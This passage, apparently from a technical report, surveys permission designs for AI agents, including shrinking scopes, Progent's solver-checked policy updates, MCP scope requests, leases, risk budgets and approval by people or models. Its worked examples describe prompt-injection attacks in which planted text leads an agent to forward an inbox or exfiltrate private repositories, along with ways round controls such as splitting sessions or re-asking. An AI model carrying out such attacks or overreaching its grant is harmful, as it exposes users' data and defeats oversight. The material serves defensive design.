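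Admit<sub>Ψ</sub>(*a*) ⇒ Admit<sub>S</sub>(*a*),

so declaring an intent can't add a resource or action type to the scope. Once the session has begun, the scope can only narrow, and a sub-agent receives only what its parent's scope and its own role have in common.

There is an exception for combinations of actions. The system can forbid an agent to use two permissions in the same session, such as reading a confidential file and sending an external email, but a declared intent that covers both can lift the ban. The declaration takes effect before the session starts, so it doesn't break the one-way rule. However, a careless declaration can give the agent more access than the default rules allow.

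Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test measures the enforcement without relying on the model to resist. Across 609 pairs of a task and an attack, the success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroy data and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulate it. Muruaga credits intent binding for both reductions. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same broad type of action as the task. For example, if a user lets an agent write to a calendar, the agent can also add the attacker's entry.

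The restrictions also blocked legitimate work. Without any approvals, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks than an unrestricted one. When a simulated person approved every high-impact action that needed approval, the gap shrank to 8.6 points, recovering more than a third of the loss. Because the simulated person always agreed, the test measured the benefit of asking but not the risk of a wrong answer.

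The one-way rule also applies only within a session. In one of Muruaga's own attacks, the agent reads confidential data in one session and sends it out in another, which the system allows because it keeps no history between sessions. An agent that can start its own sessions could escape a monotonic scheme's limits in the same way.

### What each scheme gets wrong

The case for permissions that only shrink is strongest when someone is trying to manipulate the agent, because an attacker can misuse whatever remains in *A*(*t*) but can't add to it.

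The scheme then depends heavily on how well the owner chose *A*(0). Starting again with more permission takes time and may lose work, so an owner who has once granted too little will probably grant more next time. The Codex users who let every "python" command run outside the sandbox reacted to interruptions in much the same way. A monotonic scheme that starts with nearly every permission still satisfies the definition, but it protects very little.

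A revocable scheme lets the owner begin with a small set of permissions and add to it as the agent learns what the task needs. Whoever approves an addition can make a mistake, and the agent's own account of the problem may help persuade them. If the approver would agree to anything that sounds plausible, the worst case is as bad as granting everything at the start, even if *A*(*t*) is small most of the time.

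The better scheme therefore depends on whether the owner is more likely to misjudge the task beforehand or a request made during it. The failing build is a case for a revocable scheme, because the owner can judge a request to publish one named release, made after the tests have passed, more easily than they could judge that morning whether to grant a general permission to publish.

### Narrowing automatically, widening by approval

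A mixed design keeps most of the benefits of both. The owner sets a ceiling *C*, which no approval during the task can exceed, and a smaller starting set *A*(0) ⊆ *C*. The rule for each later step is

*A*(*t*+1) ⊆ *A*(*t*) ∪ *W*(*t*), with *W*(*t*) ⊆ *C*,

where *W*(*t*) is empty unless someone entitled to widen the grant has approved an addition. Between approvals, the scheme is monotonic. Anyone, including the agent, can narrow it without asking.

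For the build agent, *C* might include accessing the library's repository and publishing that one package, but exclude changing the owner's password or publishing anything else. The agent starts with access to the repository only. When the fix is ready, the owner approves one release, and the permission ends once the agent has used it. Even an owner who approves a request without reading it can't grant a permission outside *C*.

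Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, similarly argue that permissions should shrink as they pass from one agent to another, and that the system should decide on each action when the agent attempts it instead of relying on broad trust at the start. In the mixed design, a sub-agent that needs more permissions would send a request to the owner. The parent agent could pass the request on, but could approve it only if the parent already held the permission and the owner had allowed it to delegate.

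The system has to recognise which changes are narrowings, and their wording can be misleading. Deleting a line from the settings file, for example, is a widening if that line forbade something. Replacing permission to write to the source folder with permission to write to the tests folder removes one permission and adds another, so it needs approval. A change is a narrowing only if the new set of allowed actions lies entirely inside the old one, and Progent automates this comparison. If a system can't tell, it should treat the change as a widening.

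Temporary restrictions need the same treatment. If a rule suspends publishing for ten minutes after the agent opens an unfamiliar web page, an attacker may only have to wait for the permission to return. Under a strict version of the mixed design, the suspension lasts until the owner lifts it.

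## Deciding whether to grant more permission during a task

In the mixed design, any expansion of the agent's permissions needs approval. When the agent is refused an action, or predicts that its plan will lead to a refusal, the agent or its harness requests more permission. A person, a model or a fixed rule decides on the request. If the answer is yes, the service that keeps the record adds the permission, and the enforcement point allows the action.

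In the failing build, the agent tries to publish, the enforcement point blocks it, and the owner gets a request for permission. Two common problems are that the request covers more than the action needs and that whoever decides approves it without looking closely.

### How web services ask for more access

This problem arose on websites before it arose with agents. OAuth, the standard that lets an app use part of someone's account on another service, divides access into named scopes, such as reading files or sending mail. If an app requests every scope at sign-up, the user has to judge a long list before they know what any of it is for.

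Google's *How to handle granular permissions* recommends incremental authorization instead. The app first requests only the scopes it needs to start, and later asks for others in a context that "identifies the reason for the request". Denniss (2018) tried to standardize the practice in *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization*, but the draft expired.

Denniss notes that when an app requests more permissions, the consent screen typically hides the scopes the user has already granted or marks them as approved. This makes the screen shorter, but it can hide the most important part of an agent's request, which is how the new permission combines with the old ones. Suppose a user lets an agent read private mail in the morning, and in the afternoon the agent asks to post on a public forum. Posting looks harmless on its own, but the risk comes from the agent holding both permissions, so the second request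 should also mention the first permission.

MCP has adopted the incremental approach for servers that agents reach over the web. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that receives a request without sufficient scope should refuse it and list the scopes the operation needs. If *S* is the set of scopes the agent's client program has requested before and *R* is the set the server lists, the client asks for

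*S* ∪ *R*

and then retries the original request, no more than a few times. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the July 2026 revision clarified this rule partly with long-running agents in mind. Without the union, an agent that gained permission to write files might lose its permission to read them.

The rule also makes scopes accumulate, because nothing in this procedure drops a scope that the agent has finished with. *S* contains the scopes the client requested, which may be more than the user granted, so the next request could include a scope the user already declined. Under the protocol's security guidance, clients should remember recent failures so that they don't keep asking for denied scopes.

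Servers can choose how many permissions, or scopes, to ask for. The Model Context Protocol's guidance on keeping scopes small describes a minimum approach, which lists only the scopes the refused operation needs, and an extended approach, which adds those the server expects the client to need soon. It recommends an intermediate approach, which adds related scopes that are commonly used together. This reduces interruptions, but the user then approves permissions that no current action requires. If the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises, because a general-purpose client seldom knows enough to choose.

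Even under the minimum approach, an agent that needs to change one file may get permission to write to all of them, so a separate check on each call has to restrict it to that file.

### Who can decide

| Who decides | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Gives the same answer however persuasive the request is | Can't judge a case its writer didn't foresee |
| A model | Can read every request, at any hour | Can misread what the user wanted, or fall for a misleading request |
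| The user | Knows what the task is for | May be away, or may have stopped reading the requests |
| The organisation | Can set limits that no user or agent can override | Knows the person's role but not the task |

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how well some of these perform when they choose permissions at the start of a task. The tasks were written requests from staff in six departments of an invented company. Compared with granting every permission, limits based on each department's role removed 27.9% of the exposure, with each permission weighted by how dangerous it is. Adding a model that read the task description raised this to 84.4%. Fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions then added no measurable benefit. When the model was unavailable, those rules removed 11.5–13.6% of the exposure left by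 the role limits in three departments, but blocked 6–31% of the departments' legitimate tasks.

The 84.4% includes permissions that the model was wrong to remove. On 100 test tasks, a small model trained for the job granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, had rates of 42% and 11%. Noyan had decided beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they needed, and no setting of either model met that standard. Choosing permissions better at the start therefore reduces requests during the task, but many will remain.

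### Progent: a solver sorts the requests

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) describes the most fully worked-out system for handling these requests. A model writes the agent's policy and revises it as the task goes on, but it can't widen the agent's permissions on its own. A separate program compares each proposed policy with the current one, applies it at once if it only narrows the permissions, and otherwise holds it for approval.

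A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow Slack messages when the recipient is alice". Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. By default the agent then receives a message explaining the refusal, so it can try something else.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies the same test as the mixed design, so an update from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and otherwise a widening, which Shi and colleagues call an expansion. The sets may be far too large to list, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, let Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*) be true when the arguments *v* match at least one rule in *P* that allows the call and none that forbids it. The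 solver checks whether

∀*v*: Φ<sub>*P*′</sub>(*v*) ⇒ Φ<sub>*P*</sub>(*v*).

Suppose the current policy allows messages only to "alice", and the new one allows any name beginning with "alice". The solver will find a name, such as "alice2", that only the new policy allows, so the update has to wait even if it looks like a minor correction.

The model proposes updates in two stages. It first uses the user's request, the available tools and the agent's latest call to judge whether the policy might need to change. It doesn't see the result of the call at this stage, so text planted in the result can't trigger an update. The model reads the result and writes a new policy only if it has judged that a change might be needed. Planted text can still influence the new policy, which is why the solver's check comes afterwards.

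Shi and colleagues illustrate the process with the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy in force at step *i* is *P*<sub>*i*</sub>.

| Policy | What has just happened | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*<sub>1</sub> | The user makes the request | Allows a search for that one email | Starting policy |
| *P*<sub>2</sub> | The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Adds reading email, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Widening, needs approval |
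| *P*<sub>3</sub> | The lookup shows that the user's Slack name is "alice" | Limits Slack messages to alice | Narrowing, applies at once |
| *P*<sub>4</sub> | One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker | None | See below |
| *P*<sub>5</sub> | Progent blocks the agent's attempt to forward the inbox | None | The agent posts the summary to alice |

At *P*<sub>4</sub>, the model may recognise the injection and leave the policy unchanged. If it is fooled, it proposes adding permission to send email, the solver classifies this as a widening, and the approver can refuse. The agent in the example follows the injected instruction, but the policy has no rule that allows sending email.

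The solver can't distinguish the good widening from the bad one. At both *P*<sub>2</sub> and *P*<sub>4</sub>, the model asks for more permission because of an email. The difference is that the user told the agent to follow the first email, and the approver has to notice this. At *P*<sub>2</sub>, the approver also allows Slack messages to anyone, because the agent doesn't yet know the user's Slack name. Slack messages are limited to alice one step later, and only because the model proposes that limit.

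Shi and colleagues' formal definition and algorithm treat an update that adds one permission and removes another as an expansion, so the whole update waits for approval, including the removal. If the approver refuses, the agent keeps the permission that the update would have removed. At one point, however, they describe an expansion as a strictly larger set of allowed calls and everything else as a narrowing, which would let a mixed update through without approval.

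A designer could split the update, applying the removals at once (leaving the agent with *A*(*P*) ∩ *A*(*P*′)) and asking the approver about the additions. This is better when the removal is a precaution, such as cutting off web access while the owner considers a release. It works badly when the update replaces one permission with another. For example, if the update corrects the address of the only permitted recipient, the agent can't write to anyone until the approver answers.

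Progent also accepts fixed rules from an organisation or user, which the model's policy can't override. These rules resemble the ceiling in the mixed design, but only for calls they explicitly forbid. The model's policy governs calls the rules don't mention.

### What Progent's results measure

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another prompt injection benchmark. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

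These are good results, but they provide little evidence about the guarantee. Shi and colleagues had the system accept every update that widened permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver still sorted the updates, but the system accepted both kinds. The attack success rates were therefore low because the model wrote policies that left out the attacker's calls, even after reading the attacker's text. Three attacks aimed at the updating process raised the success rate only slightly.

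Shi and colleagues compared four approval settings on AgentDojo.

| Setting | What happens to updates | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Updates off | The starting policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Refuse all widenings | Narrowings apply, widenings don't | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Accept everything | Narrowings and widenings both apply | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the starting policy and every widening | 0% |

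Most of the protection came from the starting policy, which the model wrote from the user's request alone. The 0% for manual approval is a best case, because it assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who makes no mistakes. Such a reviewer wouldn't allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious address.

On AgentDojo, where the tasks are everyday errands, only 6% of policy updates widened the agent's permissions, so a reviewer would have had little to read. An agent that spends an afternoon tracking down a fault might need extra permissions more often.

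The main experiments used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Other experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta-SecAlign-70B, all from 2025. Newer models probably write better policies and resist more injections on their own. Claude Sonnet 4 already followed only 6.8% of the attacks without Progent, and 0.5% with it. The solver's comparison doesn't depend on the model, so that part of the design isn't out of date.

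### When people decide

If a system's guarantee ends once a person approves a request, its safety depends on how well people judge requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they can disagree when they have something substantial to read.

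Anthropic reports an experiment that gives more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though testers who got that far may also have been the quickest to click through prompts. They worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them, and Anthropic was comparing them with a feature of its own product. Owners protecting their own code would probably refuse more often, but they would have to refuse far more often for a prompt alone to be a strong safeguard.

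Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

One possible remedy is to let users decide in advance, while they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which involved email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

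One group of participants approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
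|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time once the minutes spent choosing them were included.

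This is because participants mostly put off the decision, setting 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, and these approvals made up 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category.

Why they approved so much is less clear. Yan points out that this group saw prompts only for actions they had marked "ask", so the groups' approval rates aren't directly comparable. Writing the rules may also have made people feel they had already been careful, but the study didn't test this. Its four categories were broad, and a narrower rule, such as one that allows spending only on the airport ride, might have been easier to commit to. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control,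 so designers can't rely on users to notice when their protection is weak.

### When a model decides

Coding agents are moving from human approval to model approval. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable reviewing agent.

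Auto mode allows read-only tools and edits inside the project without review. For most other actions, a quick filter looks for anything suspicious, and a slower check examines whatever the filter flags. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic explains that it leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead the check to a bad decision, and the results of earlier calls, which could contain injected text. Auto mode also sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows every "python" command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

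In Anthropic's first published tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated something the user had said as approving more than it did. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. A clear record of what the user approved would help more with these mistakes than better detection of danger.

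Apollo Research, a safety company, added artificial attacks to recordings of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve later versions of the check. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, ten times each, on agents using a web browser. None succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. The approving model added little protection, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when the latest Claude models ran without it. The difference was larger in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the reviewing agent. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewing agent.

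A model is probably a better approver of routine actions than a person who has already answered fifty prompts. It is a weaker choice for the few actions that could do lasting damage, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the build case, a model could decide whether the agent may download another component, and the owner would decide whether to publish. The owner would then see one request instead of dozens and be more likely to read it.

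Mistaken approvals also differ in how much they allow. Auto mode checks actions one at a time, so a mistaken approval lets one command through. In Progent, an approved expansion of permissions stays in the policy until a later update removes it, so one mistake can allow many calls.

### What a request should show

A request to the owner of the library might look like this.

| Part | Poor version | Better version |
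|---|---|---|
| Exact action | "Publish the fix" | Upload version 2.4.1 of this package, built from these files, to the public registry |
| Reason | "Needed to complete the task" | The protected tests pass, and other projects can't use the fix until it is released |
| Duration | "Allow publishing" | One upload, within the next 30 minutes |
| Narrower alternative | None | Prepare the release as a draft, and let the owner publish it |

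The enforcement point should fill in the request's action from the call the agent is trying to make. If files change after approval, the approval may no longer match the action. Only the agent can give its reason, so the request should label the reason as the agent's words and separately show any facts the system has confirmed, such as test results. An approver who finds the reason convincing still has to check that it justifies this action and not a broader one.

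A grant with a set duration is a lease, and some designs also limit how much extra permission an agent can hold. MCP's refusals list scopes and may include a short description, but they have no standard field for a duration. The client has to add the duration and any other details for the user to see them.

A narrower alternative is the part of a permission request that an agent is least likely to offer unprompted. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. They argue that agents seldom have any way to compare how much permission different plans would need. A harness can partly compensate by looking for a less powerful tool that does the same job and showing it beside the request. This gives the owner an option besides granting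 the full request or stopping the work.

If the owner agrees, the record should contain the action as the owner saw it, so that approval for version 2.4.1 doesn't become approval for releases in general. The system should also record refusals. An agent that keeps rewording a request may eventually catch the owner in a hurry, so the system should compare the requested actions and reject repeats, however they are worded. To limit persistence, auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session and asks the user, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask.

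## Limiting how long and how much extra permission is held

When the owner approves the upload of version 2.4.1, they are judging one set of files that has just passed its tests. If the approval gives the agent a general permission to publish, the agent keeps that permission after the reasons for it no longer apply. An hour later, the agent might have read a forum post containing injected instructions, or have version 2.5 half finished, and the enforcement point would still let it publish.

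People often leave permissions in place after they are needed. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which administrators forgot to remove access they had meant to be temporary. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis that found cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It is safer to choose a permission's end point when granting it.

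### Four ways to limit a grant

Besides a lease, the owner can use a single-use grant, which ends after one action, or a usage quota, which allows a set number of actions or amount of data. A fixed upper limit, like the ceiling *C* in the mixed design, rules out some permissions however convincing the request sounds.

Leases and quotas protect against different things. Suppose each use of a permission can do at most *c* damage, the agent can use it *u* times a minute, and the grant allows *q* uses within a lease of ℓ minutes. The most damage the agent can do is

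*c* × min(*q*, *u*ℓ).

An agent that can send 30 emails a minute could send 600 during a 20-minute lease. A quota of five emails would limit it to five, even if the lease lasted all afternoon. Because agents work so fast, a lease limits damage less than it would for a person. A lease mainly protects against injected text that the agent reads after the lease has ended, when the agent no longer has the permission.

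The grant for version 2.4.1 needs its limit of one upload as well as its 30-minute lease, because a single bad release can do all the damage. Quotas need to be set more carefully for longer jobs, where they can stop legitimate work halfway.

### Leases in sudo and Android

Operating systems have used leases for years. On Linux and similar systems, the sudo command lets a user run another command as the administrator after typing a password. Sudo then doesn't ask for the password again for 5 minutes by default, according to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS_TIMESTAMP(5)*, or 15 minutes, according to Ubuntu's *sudoers_timestamp*, another version of the same manual page. There is evidently no single right length. Setting the time to zero makes sudo ask every time, according to older security advice in MITRE ATT&CK's *Sudo Caching Mitigation*.

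By default, sudo keeps a separate record for each terminal, so a password typed in one window doesn't count in another. Within that terminal, a user who types the password to install one program can run other administrator commands until the lease expires. An agent running commands in the same terminal might be able to do so too, although its user never approved them. A lease for an agent should be limited to a specific operation as well as a set time.

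Android has offered one-time permissions since version 11. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation for app makers, a user can let an app use the location, microphone or camera "Only this time". The same version introduced auto-reset, which removes sensitive permissions from apps the user has stopped opening. 9to5Google reports that an app must go unused for at least three months before its permissions are reset.

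Disuse is a good sign that nobody needs a permission any more, and an agent platform could revoke permissions after minutes of disuse instead of months. But an idle timer only catches forgotten permissions. An agent following injected instructions keeps using the permission, so the timer would never run out.

Auto-reset also has gaps that an agent platform could easily reproduce. XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices* (2021) lists exemptions for device administrator apps and for permissions fixed by a company's policy, and reports that developers can ask users to turn the feature off. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) reports that some permissions came back after a reset. Similarly, an agent restart could reload an old settings file and restore an expired lease.

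A permission can also grow while the user believes it has stayed the same. Android sorts permissions into groups, and *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) describes how an app approved for one permission in a group can gain others without the user noticing. An agent's lease on "repository access" would have the same weakness if the platform later added new operations to that category.

### Paying for access out of a budget

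Leases and quotas apply to one grant at a time, so an agent can still collect many small grants. A budget limits the total. The idea came from work on secret information, where the users were people. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, argued that the military was wrong to minimise the risk of leaks. The panel wanted the government to decide how much risk it could tolerate and then share information up to that level (Secrecy News, *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System*, 2004).

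JASON suggested measuring the risk in tokens. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, quote its example, in which one token is the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document for one day, in electronic form only. They note that JASON gave no general method for calculating the risk of other kinds of access in tokens. Their own system allows low-risk requests and refuses very risky ones. It can also allow requests in between, subtracting the extra risk from the employee's limited risk budget.

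Salim and colleagues applied budgets to organisations that assign permissions by job role, mainly with hospitals in mind, where a refusal can harm a patient. In a study of Norwegian hospitals that they cite, 17% of all accesses to patient records went through an emergency override, which was too many to check. Under their scheme, each employee gets a budget for a set period, pays a base price for access that belongs to the job, and pays a multiple of that price for anything else. In one example, an intern has 200 units a week, and a task outside his roles has a base price of 7 units, which a multiplier of 5 raises to 35. He can perform the task in an emergency, but at most five times a week.

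Salim and colleagues also described possible problems. Staff would have to keep deciding whether an access was worth the price, and some might avoid records they needed. Others might rush to spend their leftover budget before it expired at the end of the period. Administrators would have to price every task and estimate how often each employee would perform it. The scheme had not been tried on real users.

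### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed a version for agents, called elastic least privilege. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions, which cost nothing. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most the agent can hold without a change of policy, which corresponds to *C* in the mixed design. Parkinson and colleagues use "ceiling" differently, for a list of operations and combinations that the agent must never have in one session. One forbidden combination, from Meta's Agents Rule of Two guideline, is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or communicate outside.

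Any permission above the baseline is leased for a limited time. Read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3, and administrator permission, which allows changing settings or other people's access, 9. A lease lasts at most *L*/*w* minutes, where *w* is the weight. With *L* = 60, the agent can hold read permission for up to 60 minutes, write permission for 20, and administrator permission for just under 7.

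While it holds extra permissions, the agent pays for them by the minute. The rate is

ρ = *s* × Σ *h*<sub>*g*</sub>*w*<sub>*g*</sub>,

where the sum covers every extra grant *g* that the agent currently holds. The multiplier is

*s* = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. If the combination has three properties, one gives *s* = 1.5 and two give *s* = 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, however much budget is left. The multiplier applies to all the extra permissions at once, so a new one that brings the session closer to a forbidden combination makes the others more expensive too.

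The factor *h*<sub>*g*</sub> is at least 1 and rises with the number of recent requests, including refused ones, so it penalizes bursts of requests. Its effect fades with time.

The budget refills steadily up to a maximum. If it reaches zero, the service that issues the agent's credentials withdraws every extra permission. If the agent requests something inside the envelope that exceeds its remaining budget, the owner decides whether to add to the budget for that purpose.

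The new feature for agents is that the model can see, while it plans, how much of the budget each permission uses. It can compare how much more each tool would use, check how much its unused permissions are using, and give those permissions back early. A refusal includes the reason and any alternative that would use less of the budget. Since the task stops when the budget runs out, a model trying to finish the task has a reason to use less.

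### A build fix and an attack

In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another, D, and owns 48 private ones. The agent can always read the public issues on A and D. Anyone can write those issues, so the session starts with untrusted input and *s* = 1.5. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The agent first fixes a failing build in A and later summarises the issues on D. One of the issues on D contains injected instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it.

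| Minute | Event | Cost per minute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The agent gets permission to read A's code | 1.5 |
| 46 | It has found the fault and adds permission to write | 14 |
| 52 | It has saved the fix and gives up both permissions | 0 |
| 92 | Following the injected instructions, it gets permission to read one private repository | 3.5 |
| 96 | It asks to open a pull request on D, which would make the code public | Refused by the ceiling |
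| 99 | It gets permission to read an eighth private repository | 49.3 |
| 100 | It asks for a ninth and can't afford it, so the request goes to the owner | 49.3 |
| Just after 110 | The budget runs out and the agent loses all eight | 0 |

Writing to a public repository counts as outside communication, so the second permission in the build fix doubles *s* to 3. The fix uses 93 units in total. If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units and held write permission more than three times as long.

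In the attack, the agent uses its budget at a rising rate because it holds access to more repositories and because it keeps asking. The system accepts a request only if the budget could cover ten minutes at the new rate without refilling. At minute 100 that would take about 590 units, but only about 450 remain according to the formulas, so the system doesn't accept the request. The agent keeps asking, and the owner receives one request listing 22 private repositories in the middle of a job that needs none of them. The owner can judge that list much more easily than 22 separate prompts.

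The ceiling prevented the leak in this example, and the budget contributed less. The agent had access to each of the eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes, long enough to read a great deal. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure (how much permission an agent holds and for how long), but that a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend that irreversible actions either require approval every time or be forbidden.

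Unless the owner adds to the budget, the total of weight × minutes held over *t* minutes can't exceed 600 + 5*t*, whatever the model does, apart from any excess caused by delays in withdrawing permissions. This limit holds only if every action goes through the service that issues the credentials. A password stored inside a tool doesn't use up any of the budget, because the service has no record of it.

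The refill rate needs as much thought as the size of the budget. At 5 units a minute, the agent in the example could renew its permission to read one private repository indefinitely, since that uses little more than 3 units a minute. An owner who wouldn't accept this should take that repository out of the envelope or lower the rate.

### Do the old objections still apply?

Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents avoid much of the trouble budgets caused for people. A model can consider a price at every step without tiring. The budget refills continuously, so an agent has no reason to spend what is left before a period ends. They base prices on classes of operation that platforms already use, such as GitHub's ranking of roles from read to administer.

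The first reply is convincing about fatigue, but a model may read a price and ignore it. The second mostly works, but a budget stops refilling once it is full, so an agent trained to use everything available could still learn to spend before then. The reply about prices is the weakest. GitHub's ranking shows that writing is more powerful than reading, but not that it should use three times as much of the budget. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the amounts are arbitrary and suggest adjusting them against recordings of normal and malicious runs. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that earlier research focused much more on how to add budgets to access control than on how large they should be.

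Salim and colleagues expected staff to save their budget partly because running out early made an audit more likely. Agents don't fear audits, so the system has to enforce the budget.

Nobody had tested elastic least privilege when Parkinson and colleagues published it, and no test seems to have appeared since. The worked example comes from a short simulation with numbers chosen to show how the parts behave. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer less permission, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for leases and firm limits is much stronger than the case for showing prices to the model.

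### Choosing the length of a lease

The time the step normally takes is a good starting point for the length of the lease. Suppose the build agent usually takes 12 minutes to edit the faulty files and run the tests, and 18 on a slow day. A 20-minute lease would cover nearly every run, but a 10-minute lease would expire during most of them. The owner would then get extra requests and probably read them less carefully.

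The owner should then ask how much damage the agent could do in those 20 minutes. If it can only change files in a repository that keeps its history, the owner can restore them, and 20 minutes is reasonable. If it can read customer records, it could copy all of them in that time, so a quota set to the number of records the step needs would help much more than a slightly shorter lease. When a single use could do unacceptable damage, as with publishing, the grant should cover one exact action, with the lease only as a backup.

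The *L*/*w* rule accounts for how powerful an operation is but not how long the work takes. A job that needs write permission for 25 minutes would run past the 20-minute limit. The owner could raise *L*, but that would lengthen every other lease too. It is often better to split the job, so that the agent gives up write permission while the tests run and asks for it again if they fail.

Renewing a lease should require a new request and a check that the step is still under way. If the lease renews automatically whenever the agent uses it, the permission could last as long as the task. When an agent needs the same lease in task after task, Parkinson and colleagues suggest asking the owner whether to add the permission to the baseline. They warn that frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time.

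## Reducing permissions after the agent reads untrusted or private data

A lease ends at a set time, whatever the agent reads before then. If the build agent opens a public forum thread in the first minute of a 20-minute lease, injected text in the thread could influence how it uses the permission for the remaining 19 minutes. To limit this, the system can narrow the agent's permissions based on what it has read. Once the agent has read text that an outsider could have written, the system blocks actions that could do damage, such as publishing a release. It also blocks ways to send data out, such as posting on the forum, after the agent reads private data.

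Data that an agent has read stay in its context after it loses access to the source. An agent that has read a file of customer records could post them an hour after its permission to read the file has expired. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep the restriction until the system discards the whole context. The agent can't avoid the restriction by asking for a new session, since the system creates one only when the owner starts a task, and sub-agents inherit the restriction. This works only if discarding the context also clears the agent's saved memory and caches. The restriction also can't cover data that the agent has passed to an unrelated person or program.

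### The low-water-mark rule

Kenneth Biba described an early version of this idea in 1977. His model ranks programs and data by integrity, meaning how far they can be trusted. In its strict form, a program can't read data below its own level or change data above it. Under the low-water-mark rule, the program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read:

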